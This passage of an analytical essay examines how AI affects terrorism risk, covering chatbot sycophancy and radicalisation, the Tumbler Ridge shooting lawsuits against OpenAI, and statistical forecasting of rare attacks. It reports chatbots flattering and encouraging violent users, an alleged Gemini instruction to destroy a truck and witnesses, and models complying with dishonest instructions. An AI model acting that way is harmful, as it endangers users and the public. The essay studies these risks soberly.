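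The trial is weak evidence that AI does not help, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence that correct answers do not always lead to practical success. The AI systems often gave wrong details on the hardest task, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of tacit knowledge would predict this, although more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that biologists had expected novices to find difficult without a teacher.

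The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants were paid, had a fully equipped laboratory, and did not have to hide their work, find materials or combine the tasks into one project. However, they could work only during fixed sessions and had to stop after eight weeks.

For a forecaster, the trial's main limitation is the age of its models. Participants used mid-2025 systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. They had GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial. Those systems are now more than a year old, and their successors are far more capable. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to the models in the trial, and a forecast about AI in 2027 needs a new one.

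### Why are there so few cases?

Chatbots have given many people usable answers, but few are known to have used them in an attack. If one user in a million had, there would be more than 1,000 cases. Tech Against Terrorism found a little over 30, or about one for every 30 million users.

This gap would appear if few people were willing to carry out attacks, but also if cases were slow to become public, safeguards stopped many attackers, or the tools were too new for their effects to have shown.

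Delayed disclosure is certainly part of the explanation. Police and prosecutors often withhold chat records until a trial, and some never release them. Boko Haram's use of AI in 2024 became widely known only in July 2026. Counts for the past two years will almost certainly grow, but mostly because researchers will learn more about attacks and plots already in the totals, since delay can hide AI's part in an attack much more easily than a massacre.

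Safeguards probably stop some people too. A refusal slows a person down, and a suspended account may frighten someone only half committed. But a person whom one chatbot refuses can try another, search the web, or choose a method that needs no advice. Safeguards are therefore a better explanation for why few attackers have used AI than for why so few people attack. They may matter more for technically demanding attacks, where the alternatives to expert help are poor. Even there, they offer less protection with open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without a company watching.

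The hardest explanation to dismiss is that the tools are new. Lone actors often prepare for months or years, so someone who began with a model released in mid-2026 might not attack until 2027 or later. People also need time to learn what a new tool can do. This explanation is most plausible for demanding attacks, because older models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. It is less plausible for simple attacks, because chatbots have never added much to what people could already do.

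Each explanation predicts something different about the next few years:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Few people are willing | More attackers use AI as everyone else does, but the number of attempts does not rise with better models |
| Cases are slow to emerge | The known number of AI cases from 2025 and 2026 keeps growing as courts release records |
| Safeguards stop people | Companies turn away many users with real plans, and attempts rise where poorly protected models spread |
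| The tools are too new | Attempts at demanding attacks rise a year or more after models become good enough to help |

Nobody can yet check most of these predictions, because the collections start from cases in which AI is known to have played a part. For every attack and foiled plot, investigators would need to record whether they looked for AI use and whether they found any. Where they found it, they would also need to record the attacker's prompts, the model's responses and whether the attacker relied on them. Comparing attackers with extremists who did not attack would show how much of this use is ordinary.

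AI companies hold the rest of the evidence. Meta told the Irish Examiner that it had contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. That figure covers threats on all its services, and Meta did not say how many were serious. If companies published how many users asked for help with an attack, how many they reported and what investigators then found, researchers could estimate how many people had a real plan and how many of those gave up after a refusal. Repeating the laboratory trials with each generation of models would show when AI began to make a practical difference. Forecasters could then check whether attempts at demanding attacks became more common after that date.

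## Does AI change how many people want to attack?

A shortage of willing attackers protects the public, so a small change in willingness could matter a great deal. Suppose that of every 100 people who seriously consider an attack, one goes through with it. If chatbots keep one of the other 99 from giving up, attempts double. If chatbots instead dissuade a random one in 100 of the people considering an attack, attempts fall by only 1 per cent. To cancel the doubling, they would have to dissuade half of the people who would otherwise attack.

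AI could increase the number of people who want to attack by reinforcing grievances, encouraging people who are wavering, giving people something new to be angry about, or doing a part of the attack that would-be attackers could not bring themselves to do.

### Chatbots that agree

Most analysts treat a chatbot as a tool that an extremist decides to use. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, an article for GNET, argued that it is also an environment that can shape what a person wants, even if no extremist is directing the process. He proposed five mechanisms:

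- Sycophantic validation: the way developers train chatbots makes them prone to agree with users, so they offer less resistance than a friend or relative would.
- Parasocial bonding: users grow attached to a chatbot and confide in it as they would in a person.
- Incremental normalisation: each conversation starts where the last one ended, so extreme statements gradually come to seem ordinary.
- Invisibility: the conversations are private, so nobody nearby notices a change.
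- Perceived autonomy: the chatbot's replies echo the user's own reasoning, so the resulting beliefs feel self-made and are harder to dislodge.

Invisibility affects whether anyone intervenes, while the other four could change what people want. Varga says some of the framework extends older theories of radicalisation to chatbots, and that the known cases do not prove a single causal pathway. He founded a company that developed a system for monitoring people's conversations with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

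Sycophancy has the best experimental support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers higher. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political views more extreme, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less extreme.

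These effects are real, but they are on quarrels and opinions rather than violence. Most people with extreme opinions never act on them, so a small shift in opinion may lead to very little extra violence. However, a few minutes in an experiment may understate the effect of months of daily use, and no researcher could ethically run a trial that encouraged violent people.

The evidence on bonding and encouragement comes from individual cases. Varga cites Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Chail had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot he called Sarai. He treated it as a partner, and it encouraged him. The chatbot may have helped him persist, but it did not give him the idea, because he had tried to get a job close to the royal family earlier that year, before he created Sarai.

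The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. His family alleges that Google's Gemini convinced him it was sentient, in love with him and under threat from federal agents. According to the suit, Gemini sent him to Miami's airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared and he attacked nobody, but he killed himself soon afterwards. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models are not perfect.

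If the family is right, a chatbot led someone with no known history of extremism to form an intention to kill. That would be a new way for people to become attackers, through delusion rather than ideology. So far this is one disputed case, and a person in a delusional state may be less able than most to carry out a long plan.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

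OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to one lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the company's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI did not tell the police because it judged that her activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat (Fortune, 2026). She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

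Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more suits in September. The suits accuse the company of failing to warn the police and of aiding the attack. According to Varga, the complaints allege that ChatGPT used its memory feature to build a profile of Van Rootselaar over months, tracked her grievances and expressed empathy. One complaint called ChatGPT a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally".

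The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to tell the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denied that the department's head was involved or that public relations played any part. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

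Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from two articles in the magazine Mother Jones. One reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made "super cute". The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the first article did not disclose its sources and the second relied on unnamed ones. The chat logs may soon provide better evidence. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge made no finding about whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

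A second possible influence emerged in October, when American prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiring in the murders. Canada's federal police had contacted the US Department of Homeland Security within days of the shooting, after receiving information from an online platform that Van Rootselaar used (RCMP, 2026). Bryant and Van Rootselaar had met online about three years earlier and talked daily on Discord in the six months before the attack, according to the complaint described in The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026).

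Prosecutors say that Bryant encouraged the attack, discussed plans for it, sent money and helped arrange a livestream, which failed. They also say that Van Rootselaar told Bryant on the day that she had killed two relatives and would carry out the shooting next, and that Bryant did nothing to stop her. But Bryant told investigators about once arguing against attacking a school because the victims would be so young, according to ABC News' *Washington state man charged with helping Canadian mass shooter plan for attack* (2026).

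Bryant has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due to begin on 21 December (Owen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*). The case will test how far American law can punish people who encourage mass shootings online, according to Crozier (2026) in *DOJ attacks mass murder fandom culture behind school shooting*.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in early December 2026 |
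|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Public relations staff overruled OpenAI's investigators | Lawsuits | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
| ChatGPT acted as a confidante and collaborator | Lawsuits | Alleged; logs due on 8 December |
| Bryant encouraged and helped the attacker | US prosecutors | Alleged; Bryant pleads not guilty |
| The attacker felt mistreated and was fixated on mass shootings | Bryant, speaking to investigators | Not yet tested in court |

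Her grievance seems to have come mostly from her own life. Bryant told investigators that she had become angrier and more suicidal, and often spoke of killing relatives and others because she felt they had mistreated her. She had been in an institution at least twice, the second time after setting fire to her room. Her fixation on mass shootings came at least partly from earlier attackers, since she watched recordings of their livestreams. She allegedly stole the guns from her family's safe and persuaded someone to buy ammunition.

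Both the chatbot and Bryant may have encouraged Van Rootselaar. OpenAI flagged her account in June 2025, and her six months of daily contact with Bryant began around August. If the lawsuit describes the flag correctly, she was already thinking about gun violence before that contact began. This does not show that ChatGPT gave her the idea, because she might have brought it to the chatbot, and she had already known Bryant for years.

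The families also have a reason to emphasise the chatbot, because they are suing OpenAI, and prosecutors have a reason to emphasise the alleged conspiracy, because they have to prove that Bryant joined it. Both accounts could be true. She might have attacked with either source of encouragement alone, only with both, or with neither.

The charges weaken the case as evidence of AI acting as a relationship rather than a tool. Varga wrote in July that Tumbler Ridge showed this most clearly, but by October prosecutors were alleging that the attacker had also talked to a sympathetic person every day. OpenAI's own systems had also detected her conversations with ChatGPT. If the prosecutors are right, a company and a person each knew that she might be dangerous, and neither told the police.

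The logs may show whether she or the chatbot first raised the idea of violence, how it replied when she expressed doubts, and whether her plans became firmer after its replies. They cannot show what she would have done without the chatbot.

### Grievances against AI

AI could also create attackers among people who never use it, if they blame it for losing their jobs or believe it threatens humanity. Workers have turned violent over machines before. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, English farm labourers burned barns and destroyed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found that riots were about twice as common in parishes where the machines had spread. This is good evidence that labour-saving technology can cause unrest, but the rioters killed almost nobody.

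Modern evidence on job losses is mixed. Krueger and Malečková's *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003) found that Hezbollah fighters who had died were slightly less likely to be poor than other Lebanese of the same age. Pah, Hagan and colleagues' *Economic insecurity and the rise in gun violence at US schools* (2017) found that such violence was more common when unemployment was high. Perhaps hardship matters more for personal violence than for political violence, though something else that rose and fell with unemployment may explain the school finding.

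A few people have carried out attacks because they opposed technology itself. Ted Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial society. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a man with throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors said the man was hostile to AI.

Both cases fit the usual pattern of attackers choosing victims they blame. Anger at AI could therefore increase attacks on companies and their staff far more than it increases indiscriminate mass killing. The historical evidence makes some rise in the attempt rate plausible, but there is too little of it to estimate how large the rise would be.

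### Letting a machine do it

Even a person who wants others dead may be unable to go through with killing them. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, might spare an attacker some of the effort, the fear or the sight of the victims, whereas a chatbot that only gives advice does not.

Experiments show that delegating to a machine makes people more willing to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about three-quarters were when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it. Fewer than 16 per cent were honest when they only chose a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

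The likely reason is that a vague goal let people profit from a lie without having to state it. Köbis and colleagues also gave openly dishonest instructions to human agents and to language models, and the models complied much more often. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but did not always prevent it.

A small lie for money is very different from murder, and the closest evidence on physical harm is much older. Stanley Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes experiments in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the procedure, 37 of 40 did. Participants were less obedient when they were in the same room as the victim.

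These results suggest that distance from the act makes it easier to take part in harm. But Milgram's participants were obeying an authority, and some doubted that the shocks were real. An attacker has to start the project alone and want its result. It is also hard to order a massacre in vague terms, so an attacker would mostly lose the excuse that helped people cheat.

Delegation might matter more by making attackers feel safer. If attacks are rare mainly because few people are willing to die or spend their lives in prison, as Drum argued, an agent that let attackers stay far away could make more people willing, provided they believed that nobody would trace the agent to them. But an AI agent may refuse, much as a human accomplice may object or talk to the police. In the cases described so far, AI has mostly supplied advice, text and images, while people carried out the violence themselves.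 The claim that agents will increase the number of would-be attackers is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from laboratory work, but no attacks have tested it yet.

### Talking people out of it

Chatbots can also weaken the beliefs behind some attacks. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against their theory. The others chatted with it about something unrelated.

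Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and about a quarter of the believers no longer thought it more likely true than false. The effect had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had expected a smaller and shorter-lived effect, because they thought such beliefs met emotional needs that evidence could not address.

Later experiments support the result and help to explain it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found much the same effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) found that the conversations no longer reduced conspiracy beliefs when the model was told not to use factual evidence. So the arguments seem to matter more than any special trust in machines.

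However, chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a chatbot discuss theories that participants were unsure about. When instructed to promote a theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when instructed to argue against one. The usual safeguards made little difference, but telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

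There is strong evidence that chatbots can change beliefs, but only weak evidence that they can prevent attacks. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and researchers had told the chatbot to challenge them. A person with a violent grievance will more often encounter or choose a chatbot trained to be agreeable. Nobody has measured whether these conversations reduce violence, and doing so would take an enormous trial because violence is so rare.

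There is even less evidence on how refusals affect would-be attackers. A refusal could make someone reconsider, particularly if the chatbot also suggests getting help, but companies publish no data on what people do next. Research on suicide offers a hopeful comparison, because many mass attackers are suicidal. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. But a suicidal crisis may pass within hours or days, while people often plan attacks for months. The Tumbler Ridge attacker continued to use ChatGPT even after a ban.

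OpenAI has since tried to address both problems. In a letter to a Canadian minister, it promised to improve its detection of people who return after a ban and to direct users in distress to local support. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to catch signs of danger that emerge gradually. The company has not shown that these changes prevent violence.

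### Reports to the police

A chatbot provider can also stop an attacker by telling the police, and it may see a plan that the attacker has hidden from everyone else. But it has to find very few dangerous people among a very large number of users, and most users who mention violence do so for other reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways.

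As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and that an automated system correctly flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, it produces about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Even if it wrongly flags only one in a million, more than half of the flags are false.

Human reviewers can remove many false alarms before anyone calls the police. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reports that OpenAI already had such a system in 2025, in which a small team could refer a case to the police if a user posed an imminent danger to others. The reviewers still have to judge from text whether a threat is serious, and many people who threaten violence never attempt it.

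A low threshold for reporting would send the police to many harmless people and might deter some users from confiding violent thoughts when they need help. People planning real attacks could move to open-weight models, where no company reads what they write. A high threshold misses people who are dangerous but not yet about to act. OpenAI applied a high threshold in June 2025, eight months before the attack, when there was still plenty of time to prevent it.

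False alarms are a weaker excuse in that case than they would seem from the invented numbers, because, according to the lawsuits, trained staff had reviewed the flagged account and judged the threat credible. OpenAI has since said that under its current rules it would refer the same account to the police. A report would have given the police a chance to investigate, though it might not have prevented the attack.

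Governments are now asking who should set the threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national standard in February. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats instead of regulating themselves. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

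Reporting by providers could probably prevent some attacks, since tips from others already do. The number is unknown because companies publish too little about how often their reports are right.

### How a larger pool would appear in the data

If AI makes more people willing to attack, attempts at both simple and demanding attacks should rise. If AI only supplies technical help, the number of simple attempts should hardly change, since they need little skill. More reporting by companies would lead the police to discover more plots, even if no more people were starting them.

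| | AI supplies skill | AI enlarges the pool | Companies report more users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts at simple attacks | Little change | Rise | Rise, as police find more plots |
| Recorded attempts at demanding attacks | Rise | Rise | Rise, as police find more plots |
| Share of recorded attempts that succeed | Rises for demanding attacks | Little change | Falls |
| Completed attacks | Rise mainly among demanding kinds | Rise, mostly among simple kinds | Fall |

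All three could happen at once, and a small rise would be hard to detect. START counted 332 American events in 2025. If each event prompts an average of 0.3 others, chance alone would typically move a total of that size by about 26 in either direction, and the difference between two such years by about 37. A forecaster therefore could not confidently distinguish a rise of less than about 70 events, or a fifth, from chance. The actual rise in 2025 was larger, but political events could explain it.

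A more convincing sign would be a multi-year rise in simple attacks across countries with different politics, particularly among heavy users of chatbots. Even then, heavy use may not be the cause, because people who are already angry or isolated may use chatbots more. Dated chat logs from many attackers would help separate cause from effect if violent plans usually appeared only after long use, and if similar people who were lighter users rarely formed such plans.

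## What a record of few attacks can and cannot predict

A real change in the number of attempts could take years to show in the data, and forecasters have to estimate the danger before then. They usually start from a base rate, but the base rate for a terrorist nuclear explosion is zero, which is consistent with many different levels of danger.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an attack has the same chance p of happening every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of a year without an attack is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value that would make such a long quiet period only 5 per cent likely:

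*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

The rule of three puts the upper limit on the yearly chance of an attack at 3/50, or 6 per cent, after 50 years without one.

Fifty years without an attack do not rule out a yearly chance as high as 6 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next ten years is 46 per cent. The record is therefore consistent both with the view that an attack in the coming decade is almost as likely as not and with the view that one is nearly impossible. It would take 300 years without an attack to exclude a yearly chance above 1 per cent, and 3,000 to exclude one above 0.1 per cent.

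The 6 per cent is an upper limit. If the true yearly chance were higher, the probability of 50 years without an attack would be less than one in 20. For a best guess, some forecasters use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives a yearly chance of 1/(n + 2) after n years without an attack, or about 2 per cent after 50 years. That is probably too high, because the rule assumes that every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible at the start, and hardly anyone believes that about nuclear terrorism.

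### Why a low average can hide most of the danger

A forecast has to account for the size of attacks as well as their number, because size varies so much. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people, and the largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749.

If deaths per attack followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, an attack of that size would be about 87 standard deviations above the average, which is impossible in practice. Clauset and colleagues found that attacks with at least 12 deaths fitted a power law, in which the frequency of attacks with x deaths is proportional to x^(−2.38). So attacks become about 24 times rarer with each tenfold increase in the minimum number of deaths, whether from 20 to 200 or from 200 to 2,000. They noted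 that if Americans' heights followed such a distribution with the real average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

The average death toll is almost useless for predicting the largest attacks. Without the New York attack, it would have been about 4.05 deaths instead of 4.35.

Most of the expected deaths can come from a kind of attack that has never happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary attacks kill 5,000 people a year, and that each year there is also a 2 per cent chance of an attack that kills a million. These rare attacks add an expected 20,000 deaths a year, or 80 per cent of the total. But there is a 36 per cent chance that none would happen in 50 years, and a forecaster who relied on the average from those years would predict 5,000 deaths a year instead of 25,000.

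In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the September 11 attack in New York was, given the record of other attacks. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and drew thousands of random samples from the rest. They fitted a curve to the larger attacks in each sample and used it to calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. If the curve is a power law, about one deadly attack in 37,000 would be that large, which gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one among 13,274.

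Other curves put the probability of an attack as large as the one in New York at between 11 and 35 per cent. The data could not show which curve was right, because the curves differ most for the largest attacks, and there have been few of those. Even the lowest estimate is too high to call the New York attack a freak event. Estimates based only on attacks up to 1998 were similar, so a forecaster could have known before 2001 that an attack of this size was a serious possibility.

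This method uses small attacks to learn about large ones, much as seismologists use small earthquakes. It works only if the same process produces both. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, made a similar assumption and estimated a 7 per cent chance of another attack on that scale within ten years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the group warned that nobody had shown the assumption was correct or could validate a model of events that have never occurred.

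Clauset and Woodard also treated attacks as independent of one another. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, noted that other statisticians had questioned this, and the evidence that hijackers imitated one another supports their doubts.

The method is weakest for attacks larger than any in the record. If the power law continued, an attack ten times as deadly as the one in New York would have had about a 1.4 per cent chance of happening over the same 40 years. That estimate is based almost entirely on bombings, shootings and fires, which stop killing soon after the attack. A contagious disease could keep spreading, so there is little reason to expect its death toll to follow the same curve.

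### The Lugar survey

The best-known forecast of attacks with CBRN weapons comes from a survey by Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, sent questions to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. The experts estimated the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world:

| Kind of attack | Within five years: median (average) | Within ten years: median (average) |
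|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological attack by terrorists, affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

The survey is famous for a different number, a 50 per cent chance of some such attack within five years. This figure comes from Lugar's interpretation of the answers, because the survey had no question about the four kinds of attack together. He wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70 per cent over ten, but he didn't explain how he reached either figure. CBS News reported the 50 per cent figure as the experts' conclusion, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti,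 2025) repeated it as the experts' estimate.

In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), Booker, Baxter and Scouras could not reproduce these figures. Combining the medians as if the four risks were independent gives 48 and 67 per cent, which is close, but Lugar ruled out that kind of calculation because the risks are related.

Lugar also warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. He had chosen experts whose opinions he valued, and wanted to draw attention to the danger. Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited the survey, and 105 of them used its results without rejecting its methods. They also found about three times as many answers between 50 and 59 per cent as in the ranges on either side. Many of the experts had probably written 50 per cent, which people often use to mean that they don't know.

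Booker and colleagues judged the experts to be poor predictors, and none of the four kinds of attack had happened by the time they wrote. That judgement is too harsh if it rests on one period without attacks, because someone who gives an attack a 10 per cent chance expects it not to happen and isn't proved wrong when it doesn't. Arms Control Wonk (2009), an arms control blog, wrongly suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. If the medians were right and the four risks were independent, there was still a 52 per cent chance that none of the attacks would happen in the five years.

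The evidence against the experts' estimates grew stronger as more years passed without any of the four. If the danger had stayed at the level of their five-year medians, the chance of going 15 years without one would have been about 14 per cent, or 6 per cent using their averages. So the experts probably overestimated the danger, but a careful forecaster could not have concluded that in 2010.

The forecasts in another part of the survey were more clearly wrong. Asked how many more countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years, 60 of 77 experts said between two and five, and nine said more. North Korea was the only plausible addition in that time, so at most eight experts were right, and bad luck on a single event can't explain the others' errors.

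### Predictions of another 11 September

After the 2001 attacks, many experts expected more on the same scale. In 2026, one of the scholars Georgetown University asked to look back recalled thinking, "like everyone else", that another attack was imminent.

In 2006, *Foreign Policy* magazine and the Center for American Progress surveyed 116 leading figures in American foreign policy, according to The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (2012). Seventy per cent thought an attack on the scale of September 11 was likely in the United States by the end of 2011, and another 9 per cent were certain of it. No such attack happened, and Mueller called this a 79 per cent error rate in The National Interest.

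Five years without an attack could refute only the forecasts of people who were certain there would be one. If "likely" meant 60 per cent, there was a 40 per cent chance of no attack. The agreement of 116 people doesn't add much either, because they were all predicting the same event. Still, the expectation was much too high given the record. Even Clauset and Woodard, who thought attacks of this size were more likely than most people would guess, estimated the chance of one anywhere in the world at no more than 46 per cent in a decade if deadly attacks stayed as frequent as in 2007.

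Vague words also make forecasts hard to check. In 2008 an American commission warned only that a biological or nuclear attack was likely by 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. If "likely" could mean anything from 51 to 99 per cent, the chance of no attack was between 1 and 49 per cent.

### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, made his assumptions much clearer. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, multiplied the number of capable groups by how often each would try to obtain a weapon or its material, and by the chance that an attempt would end in an explosion. In his example there are two such groups, and each has a 30 per cent chance of making an attempt in any year, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5.6 per cent chance of leading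 to an attack. The yearly chance of an attack is then

*1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034*

or 3.4 per cent, and the chance over ten years is 29 per cent.

Bunn's estimate of the ten-year risk almost exactly matches the average answer in Lugar's survey, but he says this is a coincidence. He presents his inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to try others. Halving the chance of success at two stages reduces the ten-year risk to 8 per cent. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous 15 years, which would mean that each of two groups had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year. He used 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. Using 15 per cent instead would give a ten-year risk of about 16 per cent.

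Mueller thinks the danger is far smaller. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, he argues that no state would trust terrorists with a bomb, and that terrorists who tried to make one would have to complete a long series of difficult steps in secret. He also doubts they have tried very hard. A recovered al-Qaeda computer showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction, while Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on its nerve agent programme alone.

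Mueller has counted 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome. With a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each one, it would succeed about once in a million attempts, compared with about once in eight if the chance were 90 per cent. Nobody has the data to choose between 50 and 90 per cent. The obstacles are also not independent, because a group that could overcome the first ten would probably do better than average at the rest.

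Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, conclude that any number for the risk of nuclear terrorism is misleading. They cite yearly estimates from one in three billion, by Mueller, to more than one in two, by the political scientist Graham Allison. The second figure misstates Allison's estimate. He wrote in 2004 that an attack on America was more likely than not within a decade, which is about 7 per cent a year. That is still about 200 million times Mueller's estimate. Downes and Hobbs would use models only to find out where analysts disagree.

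Nobody can check estimates of the risk of a nuclear attack the way an insurer checks estimates of car accidents. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies a rough view of the risk. Bunn put the cost of a nuclear attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 per cent chance over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. Arms Control Wonk (2007) put the yearly chance at about a tenth of Bunn's estimate and still considered the danger serious.

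No terrorist nuclear attack has happened in the 20 years since Bunn's article. The table shows how likely such periods without an attack would have been if the forecasts were right.

| Forecast | Period | Chance of no attack if the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion: median in the survey by Lugar | 2005–2010 | 90% |
| Radiological attack: median in the same survey | 2005–2015 | 60% |
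| Nuclear terrorism in America: Allison | 2004–2014 | Less than 50% |
| Nuclear terrorism: example from Bunn, extended to 20 years | 2006–2026 | 50% |
| Attack as deadly as the one in New York: Clauset and Woodard, with attacks as frequent as in 2007 | 2012–2021 | 54–81% |

None of these attacks happened, but none of the forecasts made the quiet period very unlikely. Bunn's example gave 20 quiet years a chance of about 50 per cent, while Mueller's view made them almost certain. Someone who thought in 2006 that the two were equally likely to be right should now favour Mueller by about two to one. Raising those odds to 20 to one would take about 87 quiet years in total. Bunn and Roth (2017) later called terrorist use of a nuclear bomb "a low-probability event", but Bunn had not necessarily changed his mind, since the 3.4 per cent a year in his example is also a low probability.

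Part of Bunn's model can be checked sooner. His example implies about six serious attempts per decade to acquire a weapon or its material. Investigators would probably discover some of these even if all of them failed, so a long period with no sign of any would be much stronger evidence against his assumptions than the absence of an explosion is.

### When a base rate stops applying

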